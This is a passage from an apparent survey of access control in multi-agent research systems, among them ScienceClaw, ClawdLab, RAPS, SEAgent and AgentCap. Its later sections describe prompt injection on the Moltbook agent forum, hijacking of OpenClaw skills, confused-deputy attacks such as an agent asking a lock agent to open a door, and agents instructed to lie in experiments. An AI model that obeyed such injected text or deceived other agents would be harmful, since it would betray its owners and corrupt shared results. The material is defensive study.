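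Nobody has measured these rates for research agents in different fields. In the study of failed runs by Wang, Wen and colleagues, agents usually ignored evidence against an error, which suggests that just letting outsiders read the data will achieve little. EnviSmart's audits were more successful, but its auditing agent had a specific job and specific things to check. Agents in the ARK runs also caught errors by comparing a claim with a file of results. Those agents were working on the same study, so their success is only indirect evidence that an agent from another field would help.

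In the vaccine run, the writing agent found the false explanation by looking at numerical scores. A gate based on declared skills might have withheld those scores, because its designer could easily have decided that a writing agent didn't need them.

ScienceClaw's exemption for `peer_validation` only partly solves this problem. It lets agents in any field use a finished review but does not give an outside reviewer access to the data under review. A literature agent that cannot merge or cite a toxicity table would have to work from a summary, which may leave out the detail that is wrong.

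A better arrangement would separate permission to check data from permission to build on it. EnviSmart already does something similar, since its validators can read files but cannot change them. Under this arrangement, an outside agent in ScienceClaw could open any non-confidential scientific record and post an objection, while the gate would still control which records that agent could merge into new results. The literature agent might still misread a toxicity table, but the chemistry agent would receive the mistake as an objection and could correct it before anyone used it.

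## ClawdLab and MetaGPT: limits set by role

ClawdLab, an open-source platform launched in February 2026 where AI agents form research groups, lets every agent check results but restricts who may produce them. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe the platform in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. They designed it partly in response to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where votes had pushed cryptocurrency promotions to the top. An agent's role on ClawdLab determines what work it may do, regardless of its list of tools.

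### Five roles and five types of task

Agents in a ClawdLab group, or lab, divide their research into tasks of five types. Each role opens only some of them:

| Role | Task types | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | Literature review | Finds and summarises papers |
| Research analyst | Analysis, deep research | Runs statistics, makes plots, repeats earlier results |
| Critic | Critique | Looks for faults in finished work |
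| Synthesizer | Synthesis | Combines accepted results into a document |
| Principal investigator | All five | Plans the research, checks evidence, opens votes |

An agent takes on a task by sending a request to the platform's server, which enforces the role limits. If a scout requests an analysis task, the server refuses, whatever software the scout runs. ScienceClaw's check on merges is weaker because the agent taking the data runs the check itself.

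The server controls which tasks an agent takes on, but not how it does them. Agents keep their own tools, such as web search and code execution, so a scout could run a statistical analysis on its own computer and put the result in a literature review. In its operating guide for agents, ClawdLab asks scouts and analysts to use the platform's own search and analysis services, which record each job, but an agent could ignore that request.

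Once a task is complete, any member of the lab can file a critique, and the lab must resolve it before a vote. Only the principal investigator can open the vote. To pass, a result needs more approvals than rejections, at least two votes, and votes from at least half of the active members. The operating guide instead requires votes from more than half, so two votes would be enough in a lab with four active members under the first rule but not under the guide's.

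The principal investigator is exempt from the limits on task types. It can propose a task, carry it out, check the evidence and open the vote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious principal investigator could accept work without proper evidence, and they rely on the public activity log to expose this. They also write that hard roles prevent a lab whose agents all have the same role from completing a research cycle. That holds for the four specialist roles, but if the platform allows a lab to have two principal investigators, those two could do every type of task and supply the two votes.

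Agents also choose their own roles. An agent's request to join a lab includes a role name, such as `pi`, and the operating guide describes no test of whether the agent can do the job. A ClawdLab role is therefore self-declared, much like a ScienceClaw tool list, but ClawdLab's server enforces the role's limits.

### The protein-annotation lab

Weidener and colleagues illustrate the platform with a lab that looked for mistakes in protein databases, such as wrong labels on the parts of an enzyme that do its chemical work. The lab proceeded as follows:

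1. The principal investigator proposed three literature reviews. They covered chemical changes to proteins after a cell makes them, the signals that direct proteins to their place in the cell, and the sites where helper molecules bind.
2. The scout finished two reviews and started the third.
3. The principal investigator read the results and proposed two more reviews, on the active sites of enzymes and on methods for labelling protein domains.
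4. A synthesizer joined, chose the synthesis task, found two accepted pieces of research and wrote a summary of the evidence.

The synthesizer posted its conclusions within five minutes of joining, and no person intervened. The summary has sections on three topics, although it drew on only two accepted items. Weidener and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one review could have covered two topics.

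This example shows that the task system runs, but it hardly tests the role limits. All the research tasks were literature reviews, so the scout had no reason to attempt work its role forbids, and the account mentions no critic or analyst. The scout may also have voted on its own reviews, which would make the voting less independent than it sounds. The published view of the lab before the synthesizer joined shows a principal investigator and a scout. If they were the only members, both must have voted, because a result needs at least two votes to pass.

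### Open reading and general-purpose roles

In ClawdLab, an agent's role limits which tasks it can take on but not what it can read. Under the operating guide, agents in every role begin each cycle by reading the lab's tasks, discussions, recent activity and current hypothesis. They then read every task open for voting and cast a vote with a short reason. A scout therefore votes on an analyst's statistics, and its vote counts as much as another analyst's.

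ClawdLab does almost the opposite of domain gating, because it expects agents to read and judge data from any field. An agent from outside the field has a real chance to catch a mistake, and the rule on critiques gives its objection some force. But an outside agent that misreads a result can also help vote it through.

The roles also divide work by research function, not scientific field. A ClawdLab task has an optional `domain` field, but the role limits depend only on the task type. In bio-xyz's *ClawdLab*, the platform's code repository, the entry for the research analyst lists analysis and deep research but no subject, so the same analyst could study both gene activity and ceramics.

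Under these roles, one scout in the p53 laboratory could find the papers, the protein record and the compounds, because ClawdLab's literature service searches UniProt and PubChem as well as PubMed. An analyst would predict the compounds' properties and rank them. The role limits would stop the scout from ranking the compounds, but an analyst with a poor grasp of pharmacology could still misread the predictions.

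Dividing work by function can still catch errors, because a critic has a different task from the agent that produced the result. EnviSmart's auditing agent found errors that the same model had missed while preparing the data. ClawdLab's designers also suggest giving each role a different model, so that a critic and an analyst are less likely to miss the same errors.

Nobody has measured whether these role limits improve the research. Weidener and colleagues, who developed ClawdLab, report that only their own team's agents have used it and that they have no long-term performance data. They also run Beach.science, an open forum for research agents where roles are only guidance. They could make a useful first comparison by giving the same questions to similar agents on both platforms, although the platforms differ in much more than role limits.

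### MetaGPT: subscriptions to a shared pool

A role can also determine what an agent reads. An early example is MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a simulated software company with five kinds of agent: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The product manager writes a list of requirements, the architect turns it into a design, and the work then passes through the project manager and the engineer to the tester.

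The agents publish these documents in a shared message pool. Hong and colleagues worried that agents would lose track of their tasks if they received everything in the pool, so they had each agent subscribe to the kinds of message that matter to its role. For instance, the architect follows the product manager's requirements and has less use for the tester's documents. An agent starts work only when it has received everything it depends on, so subscriptions also help order the work.

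A subscription determines which documents a MetaGPT agent receives, but the agent can still retrieve any other document from the pool. If the architect suspects that a design keeps failing for the same reason, it can look up the test results. Under a domain gate, the architect would need a qualification in testing before it could build on those results.

An agent whose subscription is too narrow may miss something useful but can still go and find it, whereas a gate that is too narrow can keep an agent from using a record even when it knows exactly which one it needs. However, a subscription does not stop an agent from fetching data that it will misread.

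MetaGPT did well for its time. With GPT-4, it solved 85.9% of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval on the first attempt. On seven larger software projects, its programs averaged 3.75 out of 4 for whether they ran properly, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev, a rival system whose agents worked together through dialogue.

These results give little evidence about the effect of subscriptions, because Hong and colleagues never tested MetaGPT without them. They did test it with fewer roles. On two tasks, an engineer working alone produced programs that scored 1.0 and needed 10 manual corrections, while a team of four roles scored 4.0 and needed 2.5. The extra roles added requirements, designs and plans, so the gain could come entirely from those documents. The amount of text processed doesn't isolate the effect of subscriptions either. MetaGPT processed about 31,000 tokens (pieces of words)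 per project and ChatDev about 19,000, but MetaGPT also wrote more than three times as much code.

### RAPS: matching messages to roles by meaning

A designer has to set MetaGPT's subscriptions in advance. RAPS, a method from February 2026, instead determines the recipients of each message as it arrives. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*. It treats an agent's role description, such as "Python Expert", as a standing request for relevant messages.

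When an agent publishes a message, it names no recipient. A component called the broker then chooses:

1. It converts the message and every role description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings.
2. It picks the one, two or three closest roles and drops any with a similarity below 0.5.
3. It drops any agent that the sender has come to distrust.
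4. It delivers the message to the agents that remain.

Before they respond, those agents rewrite their role descriptions to suit what they have received. In one example, the agents had to work out how far a driver was from home, and a general "mathematical analyst" rewrote its role as an expert in problems about distance, speed and time. By default, the new description affects only how the agent answers. RAPS can also pass it to the broker, where it changes what the agent receives later. An agent that can change what it receives in this way is much less restricted than one with a fixed allowed set.

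Li and colleagues tested RAPS with five agents on five sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. RAPS averaged 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best rival, G-Designer, and 81.0% for a single model that simply answered each question. The general-knowledge test used only 153 questions from the MMLU benchmark, so RAPS's lead over G-Designer there, 88.2% to 86.3%, amounts to three questions.

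The evidence for matching messages to roles is mixed. Without reputations and rewritten roles, RAPS does little more than this matching. This reduced version scored 83.7% on the MMLU questions, while agents connected at random scored 85.6%. It did slightly better than the randomly connected agents on one set of mathematics problems (92.8% to 92.0%) and much better on programming (88.5% to 78.2%). Perhaps who receives a message matters more when the work has distinct stages, such as design, coding and testing.

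### Agents that lie

The broker's third step depends on reputation. When one agent sends a message to another, the sender uses a language model to judge the response and marks it as good or bad. It estimates the other agent's unreliability as

bad count / (bad count + good count)

Both counts start at 1, so an agent with no marks yet scores 0.5. The sender multiplies the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new mark, which gives recent behaviour more weight. The sender stops sending messages to any agent that scores 0.7 or more.

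After one bad response, the counts are 1.9 and 0.9 and the score is 0.68, so the agent can still receive messages. After a second, the counts are 2.71 and 0.81, the score rises to 0.77, and the sender cuts the agent off. Reports from other agents can speed up or delay the cutoff.

To test this, Li and colleagues instructed some of the agents to lie. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 153 MMLU questions:

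| Agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Debate among agents | G-Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| 4 truthful, 1 lying | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| 3 truthful, 2 lying | 84.3 | 69.3 | 62.1 | 37.9 |
| 2 truthful, 3 lying | 83.0 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 15.0 |
| 5 truthful, 5 lying | 86.3 | 53.6 | 47.7 | 49.7 |

The differences are far too large to be explained by the small number of questions. With three of the five agents lying, reputation raised RAPS's score from 33.3% to 83.0%. Matching by meaning gave little protection without reputation, since 33.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing at random among four answers. A central controller was no safer. When Li and colleagues made the controller lie in another system, Puppeteer, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 13.7%.

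RAPS bases reputation on an agent's observed work, which is better evidence of competence than a declared role. But these liars were fairly easy to catch because they were instructed to lie all the time. A protein agent that is usually right about proteins but usually wrong about toxicity would be harder to handle, since a sender keeps one score per agent, not one per field. The same model also powered the agents and judged them, so the judge could make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues add that a new liar can do damage before it builds up a record.

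### Who receives the toxicity table

The differences are easier to see with a single artifact. Suppose the chemistry agent in the p53 laboratory has just finished a table of predictions, which includes the 0.9 chance that one compound enters the brain. In ScienceClaw, the literature agent could find the table in the index but couldn't merge it. The other three systems would treat it like this:

| System | Who receives the table | What the literature agent can do with it |
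|---|---|---|
| ClawdLab | Every member of the lab can read it | Discuss it, criticise it and vote on it, but not take on an analysis task (as a scout) |
| MetaGPT | Agents whose roles subscribe to chemistry results | Fetch it from the pool and use it freely |
| RAPS | Up to three agents whose role descriptions best match its text | Use it freely, if the broker delivers it |

The RAPS result would depend heavily on how the message was worded. A bare grid of numbers might not match any agent's role. If the chemistry agent added "Compound 7 is likely to enter the brain", the broker might well choose a literature agent whose role is to find papers on drugs for brain tumours. The table would be relevant to that agent's work, but the agent might still misread the 0.9. A close match in meaning shows that a message is about an agent's subject, but not that the agent can interpret the data.

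An agent that the broker passes over doesn't receive the message at that step, and RAPS has no open pool like MetaGPT's. But the broker is still only choosing readers, and no rule bars any agent from a kind of data. At the end of a run, RAPS also gathers all the messages and has one agent write the final answer. If the literature agent were chosen, it would receive the table.

### Fixed labels or matching by meaning

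A rule based on fixed labels is easier to predict than a broker like RAPS's. Anyone with ScienceClaw's map and an agent's tool list can work out before a run which artifacts the agent may merge. With such a broker, a small change of wording could move a message from just above the 0.5 threshold to just below it. Adding an agent can also change the result, because the new agent may displace another from the top three even if the message and the existing agents' roles stay the same.

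A more capable broker can reduce poor matches. When Li and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a language model, the score on programming tasks rose from 91.5% to 93.7%, but messages took longer to deliver. *Neural Router* (2026) also trades speed for better matches. Its broker uses a language model to match content to interests that agents state in plain language, even when the two share no vocabulary and simpler matching fails.

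The choice of recipient matters when only one agent can do the job. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated companies, one agent had access to the policy that decided each case, but the router failed to choose that agent in 149 of 240 runs. That agent caught the decisive clause in 84.1% of the cases it reviewed, while a generalist, which received more of the work, caught it in 35.4%. The agents bid for work by rating their own suitability, and *EAIR* concludes that a router should use independent assessments of expertise instead. A fixed rule could have sent every case to the right agent, but only if somebody had recorded which agent had the policy.

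Matching by meaning handles new kinds of data better. Suppose the p53 laboratory starts producing three-dimensional images of proteins from an electron microscope. Under ScienceClaw's rule, restricted agents can't merge the images until somebody adds the new type to the map and gives the agents a tool that produces it. A broker could deliver a description of the images to the protein agent on the first day. It could also distinguish between results that a broad label such as `pubmed_results` groups together.

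*Wactorz* (2026) offers a compromise for agents that write their own programs, without requiring anyone to agree on a vocabulary first. The system watches live messages and records which fields each topic contains. When a model writes a program to use that data, the system shows it the recorded fields and some sample messages, so it doesn't have to guess the field names. But as with schema overlap, a matching field name doesn't guarantee the right kind of data, so the model still has to check the samples.

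Fixed labels are also much easier to audit. To check why ScienceClaw refused a merge, a person needs the artifact's type, the agent's tool list and the map. To check a delivery in RAPS, they would need the exact message, all the role descriptions at the time, the embedding model and the sender's reputation scores. Some of these change during a run, so the system would have to save them at every step.

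Typed messages can also help to find faults in delivery. *CypherMAS* (2026), a test of how reliably agents pass messages along, has a strict mode in which a program can classify each error as a misrouted, lost or duplicate message. The strict format caused problems for at least one model, GLM-5.2. When it passed messages along a chain in this mode, 45% of its 1,248 messages were duplicates, compared with almost none when it could write freely.

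Wactorz also draws a map of its agents and flags any topic that no agent reads. ScienceClaw's users could make a similar list of artifact types that no agent in the laboratory may merge. The list would show some of the useful data that the gate keeps out of every agent's work.

A laboratory could combine the two methods by using fixed labels to decide what an agent may use and a broker to suggest what it should look at first. The broker could also help correct the labels by alerting a person when it repeatedly finds a close match between an agent and an artifact that the gate has refused. For example, a few reports that the gate had kept molecules from an agent with only `tdc` would show that the map is missing an input type. The gate would stay in force until somebody changed it.

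## Hostile content: the Moltbook record and access control for agents

Moltbook is a forum, opened in January 2026, where only AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its problems partly inspired ClawdLab, and it shows what agents encounter when no gate limits what they read. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model lasting memory and access to its owner's files, messages and online accounts. An agent that obeys a hostile post can therefore do serious damage.

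People were behind much of the activity. Weidener and colleagues cite security researchers who traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Michael Riegler explains that the worst manipulators had instructions to manipulate others. A hostile post poses the same risk to an agent that reads it whether a person or another agent wrote it.

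### What agents met on Moltbook

Riegler and Sushant Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, collected 19,802 posts from the network's first days. According to Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), 506 of them (2.6%) contained attempts at prompt injection. One account wrote 60 posts, each with hidden instructions for agents to upvote it and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam don't explain how they identified the attempts, and they didn't measure how many agents obeyed. Zenity Labs planted links in posts and recorded visits from agents that followed them, which shows that some agents on the network acted on what they read.

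The rate depends heavily on the sample. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, flagged 10.07% of 137,014 items, about four times the Simula figure. The methods and dates differed, and a few busy accounts can change the total greatly. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, describes two accounts, probably run by one operator, that produced 7,179 posts in a day, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute.

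10a Labs had a language model sort 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. It classed 18.28% as harmful, though most of these were "manipulative", a category the researchers warn may be too broad. Only 1.48% were malicious, which meant scams, attempts to steal passwords or keys, and instructions to run unsafe programs. Experts checked the malicious posts by hand.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, looked at how risk varies by topic. Two people labelled 381 posts, and a language model that agreed with them 91.86% of the time labelled the full set of 44,376. The last column below follows from their percentages:

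| Topic | Posts | Rated safe | Not rated safe (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 5,237 | 93.11% | 361 |
| Socialising | 14,384 | 71.79% | 4,058 |
| Viewpoints | 9,028 | 50.24% | 4,492 |
| Politics | 624 | 39.74% | 376 |
| All nine topics | 44,376 | 73.01% | 11,977 |

A much larger share of posts about politics than about technology were not rated safe, but the two topics contained almost the same number of such posts because agents wrote far more about technology. The safety rating covers harmful content in general, so insults count against a post, while a politely worded injection might not.

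The percentages partly reflect one account's activity. Jiang and colleagues found the highest rate of harmful posts, 66.71%, in the hour starting at 16:00 UTC on January 31, and 10a Labs dates the flood of nearly 5,000 posts to 16:06 that day.

### Tests with powerful skills

OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, chose 131 of these skills that an attacker would like to control, such as programs that send messages, transfer money or export data. In each trial, an agent first ran an unrelated tool whose output contained a hostile instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent then ran the skill the attacker wanted.

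Without a defence, attacks succeeded 34.2% to 66.8% of the time, depending on the model and the wording. The better of two defences, which surrounded the prompt with protective text, cut this to between 10.5% and 22.0%. The agents called some skill in at least 93.8% of trials under every condition, so an owner who checked only that the agent was still working would probably have missed the attacks.

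Wang, Xu and colleagues used three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports 12 kinds of attack on a live OpenClaw agent with four later models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a main model in ScienceClaw. Attacks on the agent's stored capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time against the strongest of three defences. Locking the agent's files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also blocked legitimate updates.

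### What a domain gate would block

Suppose the p53 laboratory's literature agent finds the hostile preprint, with its instruction to favour one compound and hide its toxicity, and stores the abstract as `pubmed_results`. If the chemistry agent has only `rdkit` and `tdc`, ScienceClaw's gate stops it from merging that artifact. This helps because the hostile text cannot influence the chemistry agent if it never reaches it.

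The same text has several other ways through:

- The literature agent has already read it, because the abstract arrived through the agent's own search and the gate checks only artifacts from other agents.
- Any other agent with a literature tool may merge the artifact, since its type is permitted.
- If the literature agent copies the instruction into a summary, the summary has the exempt type `synthesis`, and every agent may merge it.
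- An agent may read the text in a post or comment on Infinite, where ScienceClaw checks no types.

An attacker who wants to reach the chemistry agent can also put the instruction in a chemical record, such as a free-text note in a compound database. The gate would let the note through because it checks the record's type against the agent's list of allowed types and does not check the text.

A hostile sentence in a merged artifact is dangerous when a language model reads it, either in the artifact or in later output, and then writes a summary or chooses the next tool. A toxicity predictor is an ordinary program, so the same sentence in its input will either cause an error or have no effect.

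Moltbook gives a rough idea of how much a filter by subject could remove. On Jiang and colleagues' figures, 27% of all posts were not rated safe, compared with 7% of technology posts. Economics had the highest rate of malicious posts, at 6.34%. Excluding economics would have removed about 254 of the 633 malicious posts in the sample, or about 40%.

Even these figures overstate how well the gate works, because nobody on Moltbook was trying to get past a subject filter. 10a Labs found that harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, disguised as offers of new skills or free access to a model. Those are the discussions a technical agent has most reason to read.

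ScienceClaw's tool list might also limit the damage. If the README is right that an agent can run only the tools on its list, hostile text can't make the literature agent use an email tool it doesn't have. The gate on artifact types adds nothing to this protection, which comes from restricting the agent's actions.

### Least privilege and Biba's rule

Computer scientists worked on both kinds of restriction long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the powers its job requires. Anyone who takes over the program can then do only the damage those powers allow.

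Domain gating partly follows the principle of least privilege, since a specialist can merge only part of the store. But the agent's tools determine the allowed set, whatever the task. A chemistry agent that needs one property table may use every property table in the laboratory. An agent with an empty list may use everything, which is the opposite of least privilege.

Kenneth Biba dealt with trust in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a 1977 report from the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In Biba's strict policy, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which represents how far people can rely on it. Two rules then apply:

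- A program may read data only if level(data) ≥ level(program).
- A program may write data only if level(program) ≥ level(data).

The first rule keeps unreliable data from influencing a trusted program, and the second keeps an unreliable program from corrupting trusted data. If the p53 laboratory gave its synthesis planner a high level and unreviewed preprints a low one, the planner could not read the hostile abstract, whatever its type.

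Domain gating resembles the first rule in that both compare a label on the data with a property of the reader, without examining the content. But ScienceClaw's types, unlike Biba's levels, have no order, so `protein_data` is neither more nor less trustworthy than `admet_prediction`. The types describe subject matter, while an attack depends on who could have written the text. For example, an unreviewed preprint and a paper from a leading journal can both have the type `pubmed_results`.

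Strict integrity rules work poorly for research, because most of what a laboratory reads comes from outside it. Biba also described a looser policy, in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Under that policy, an agent that read the preprint could discuss it but could no longer change trusted records. Recent systems for agents work similarly.

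### SEAgent: following information to the tool

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, present SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control to enforce a fixed policy that agents cannot change or waive. They define privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Nobody knows that minimum in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with rules about where information came from and what it leads to.

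SEAgent models a system of users, agents, tools and searchable databases. It records each user request, tool call, tool or database result, and message between agents as an arrow in a graph of information flow. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the path leading to that tool matches a forbidden pattern.

The patterns rely on labels. A tool has five, which cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its output is private, and whether that output is trustworthy. Ji and colleagues credit Biba's model as an inspiration for the last of these. Agents and databases have trust labels too. The main rules in the tests were:

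- Deny a tool that writes or executes and could do moderate or high harm, if the path to it includes unfiltered results from an outside source.
- Deny any tool above low sensitivity if the path includes an unfiltered database.
- Deny any tool above low sensitivity if the path includes an unverified agent.
- Deny an email if the path includes highly sensitive personal data.

The rule on unverified agents addresses what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program that lacks a permission gets another program that has it to act on its behalf. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web-search agent from an unknown developer. Whenever the user searches, this agent asks the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and has the right tool, so in an unprotected system it opens the door. SEAgent detects that the request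 began with an unverified agent and refuses to run the tool.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against outside attacks on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, while InjecAgent contains attacks that aim to cause harm or steal data. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, they succeeded between 7.19% and 80.00% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the category, and again never against SEAgent. SEAgent's rules took effect about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, which suggests that hostile text still fooled the model but could no longer cause the harmful action.

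These zeros depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so it would allow a harmful tool labeled "low sensitivity".

There is much less evidence on communication between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused-deputy attacks, so they worked through only the front-door case. They also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with teams of agents, but without labels or rules. Those runs measured the overhead of SEAgent's memory and record-keeping, so they can't show how often its rules would interrupt honest teamwork.

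A separate test of harmless single-agent tasks points to the likely difficulty. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, in which the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted, which would let the tasks through but could also let in hostile text, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

A research laboratory would meet this problem constantly. If the p53 agents read 50 papers and then tried to order a compound, SEAgent's first rule would deny the order, because the papers are outside sources and an order has real consequences. SEAgent's policy language also allows the laboratory to have the system ask a person instead. Asking seems right for an order, but it would quickly become tiresome if every calculation needed approval.

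### AgentCap: permission for one kind of call

Agents usually hold credentials that work for a whole session, so an attacker who redirects an agent gains everything those credentials allow. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), an agent has no standing permission to use tools. It has to request permission for each call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to grant it.

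If the engine approves the request, it issues a capability, a signed digital token that permits one action on one resource for a stated purpose. The token works only for that agent and session, expires quickly, and covers a limited number of calls. The sample banking policy lets an agent send money once within 30 seconds, and only if it already has permission to check the balance. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

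AgentCap also checks where important details came from. For a payment, the recipient must appear in the user's request or in another source listed as trusted in the policy. If a hostile invoice contains a new account number, the engine blocks the payment, even though paying the bill was a legitimate task.

Ji and colleagues give an example of why this check matters. An owner asks a household agent to give a daughter access to the house and says that her ID is in a recent message. An earlier defence called CaMeL fixes the list of steps before the agent reads anything, so an attacker cannot add one. But the attacker can put a different ID in the message, so the agent carries out the correct steps for the wrong person. AgentCap could refuse that ID because it comes only from an untrusted message. The same rule would also block the daughter's real ID, unless the policy marks that part of the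 message as trusted.

When one agent passes work to another, it can hand over part of its own permission as a new token. The token must cover the same action and resource as the original and allow fewer further handovers. Its call budget and lifetime can stay the same or shrink. A supervisor with permission for three database searches could therefore let a worker make one search, but not four, and could not let it delete a record.

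An agent can still write to any other agent that the system lets it reach. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state the principle as "Communication therefore does not imply authority". If a literature agent tells a chemistry agent to order a compound, the chemistry agent still needs its own permission to place the order. ScienceClaw's gate limits which data an agent takes in, which AgentCap does not, but the gate has no rule about what the agent does next.

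Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. In each cell, the first figure is for the unprotected agent and the second for the same agent with AgentCap:

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
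| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, a modest loss for the protection it gives. The researchers wrote each policy from the descriptions of the tools and tasks and didn't change it after seeing results. But a laboratory rarely has a full list of its tasks in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well.

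Each condition was run once, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence. The evidence on delegation comes from small, controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand borrowed permissions or reuse them in another session. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used details the policy did not check, used sources it had failed to label, or aimed only to change the agent's written answer. AgentCap does not cover attacks of the last kind, because they need no forbidden tool.

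Refusals also have a lasting effect on an agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and drops by 30% after a refusal or other anomaly. One refusal takes it to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so even an agent refused by mistake would need 79 of them before it could make payments again.

### The gates compared, threat by threat

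SEAgent and AgentCap both let agents read widely and restrict what happens afterwards. Domain gating restricts the reading, or at least the merging. As a result, they stop quite different problems:

| Problem | Domain gate in ScienceClaw | SEAgent | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads data from another field | Blocks the merge, though a summary may pass | No protection | No protection |
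| A record has the right type but wrong contents | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hostile text arrives under a foreign type | Blocks the merge | Agent may read it, but rules limit harmful tools | Agent may read it, but needs permission for each call |
| Hostile text arrives under a permitted or exempt type | Passes | Same limits on tools | Same need for permission |
| One agent tells another to use a powerful tool | No protection | Denied if the sender is unverified | Denied unless the receiver has its own permission |
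| An attacker takes over an agent | Little protection, since the agent runs the check on merges itself | Limits on tools still apply | Limits on tools still apply |
| Hostile text changes only a written conclusion | Passes if the type is permitted or exempt | Usually passes | Usually passes |

No column covers every row, which is usual for defences of this kind. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 ways to attack agents through their tools and found that, in theory, none covered more than 34% of the list.

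The last row matters most for research, because a laboratory's main product is its conclusions. The hostile preprint is written to obtain a biased ranking rather than money, a password or a dangerous program, and the chemistry agent can produce that ranking with its ordinary tools and full permission. A check on the content is more likely to stop this. For instance, the laboratory could reject any ranking that lacks a toxicity prediction for each compound, as EnviSmart tests a dataset before publication.

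If SEAgent treated publishing a result as a sensitive action, its first rule would block every result that drew on an outside paper. AgentCap has a similar difficulty, since its check on important details works best when the user already knows the right answer, such as whom to pay. In research, the user can't name the best compound beforehand because that answer comes from the data.

ScienceClaw could still add a trust label next to each artifact's type. Since it already records each artifact's parents, a program could give every new artifact the lowest trust level among its parents. A summary of an unreviewed preprint would then stay untrusted, even though its type is exempt. Agents could still use the summary, but not as a basis for risky actions, so the specialists would not be isolated from one another. But most artifacts would soon have a low trust level, so the laboratory would need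 a person or a reliable test to raise the level of checked artifacts.

### Changing the data instead of refusing it

All these systems mainly allow or deny, sometimes after asking a person. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent should instead be able to redact, summarise or paraphrase what it gives out. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a confidential financial report. The manager gets the figures and client names, and the analyst gets a general overview with the names removed. The paper reports no experiments.

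The proposal concerns confidential data, but the same approach would suit a gate based on competence. ScienceClaw currently blocks the literature agent from merging the chemistry agent's toxicity table. It could instead give the literature agent a version that explains each number, which that agent would be less likely to misread.

Rewriting is less reliable against hostile text, because a language model has to read a document to summarise it and may follow instructions in it. Partly for this reason, Li, Huang and colleagues want a separate component to make these decisions, but that component would also read the request and its context. An ordinary program could filter tables by passing on only numbers and terms from a fixed list, so no instruction would get through. This would not work for the preprint's abstract, because the scientific content and the hostile instruction are both in ordinary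 sentences.
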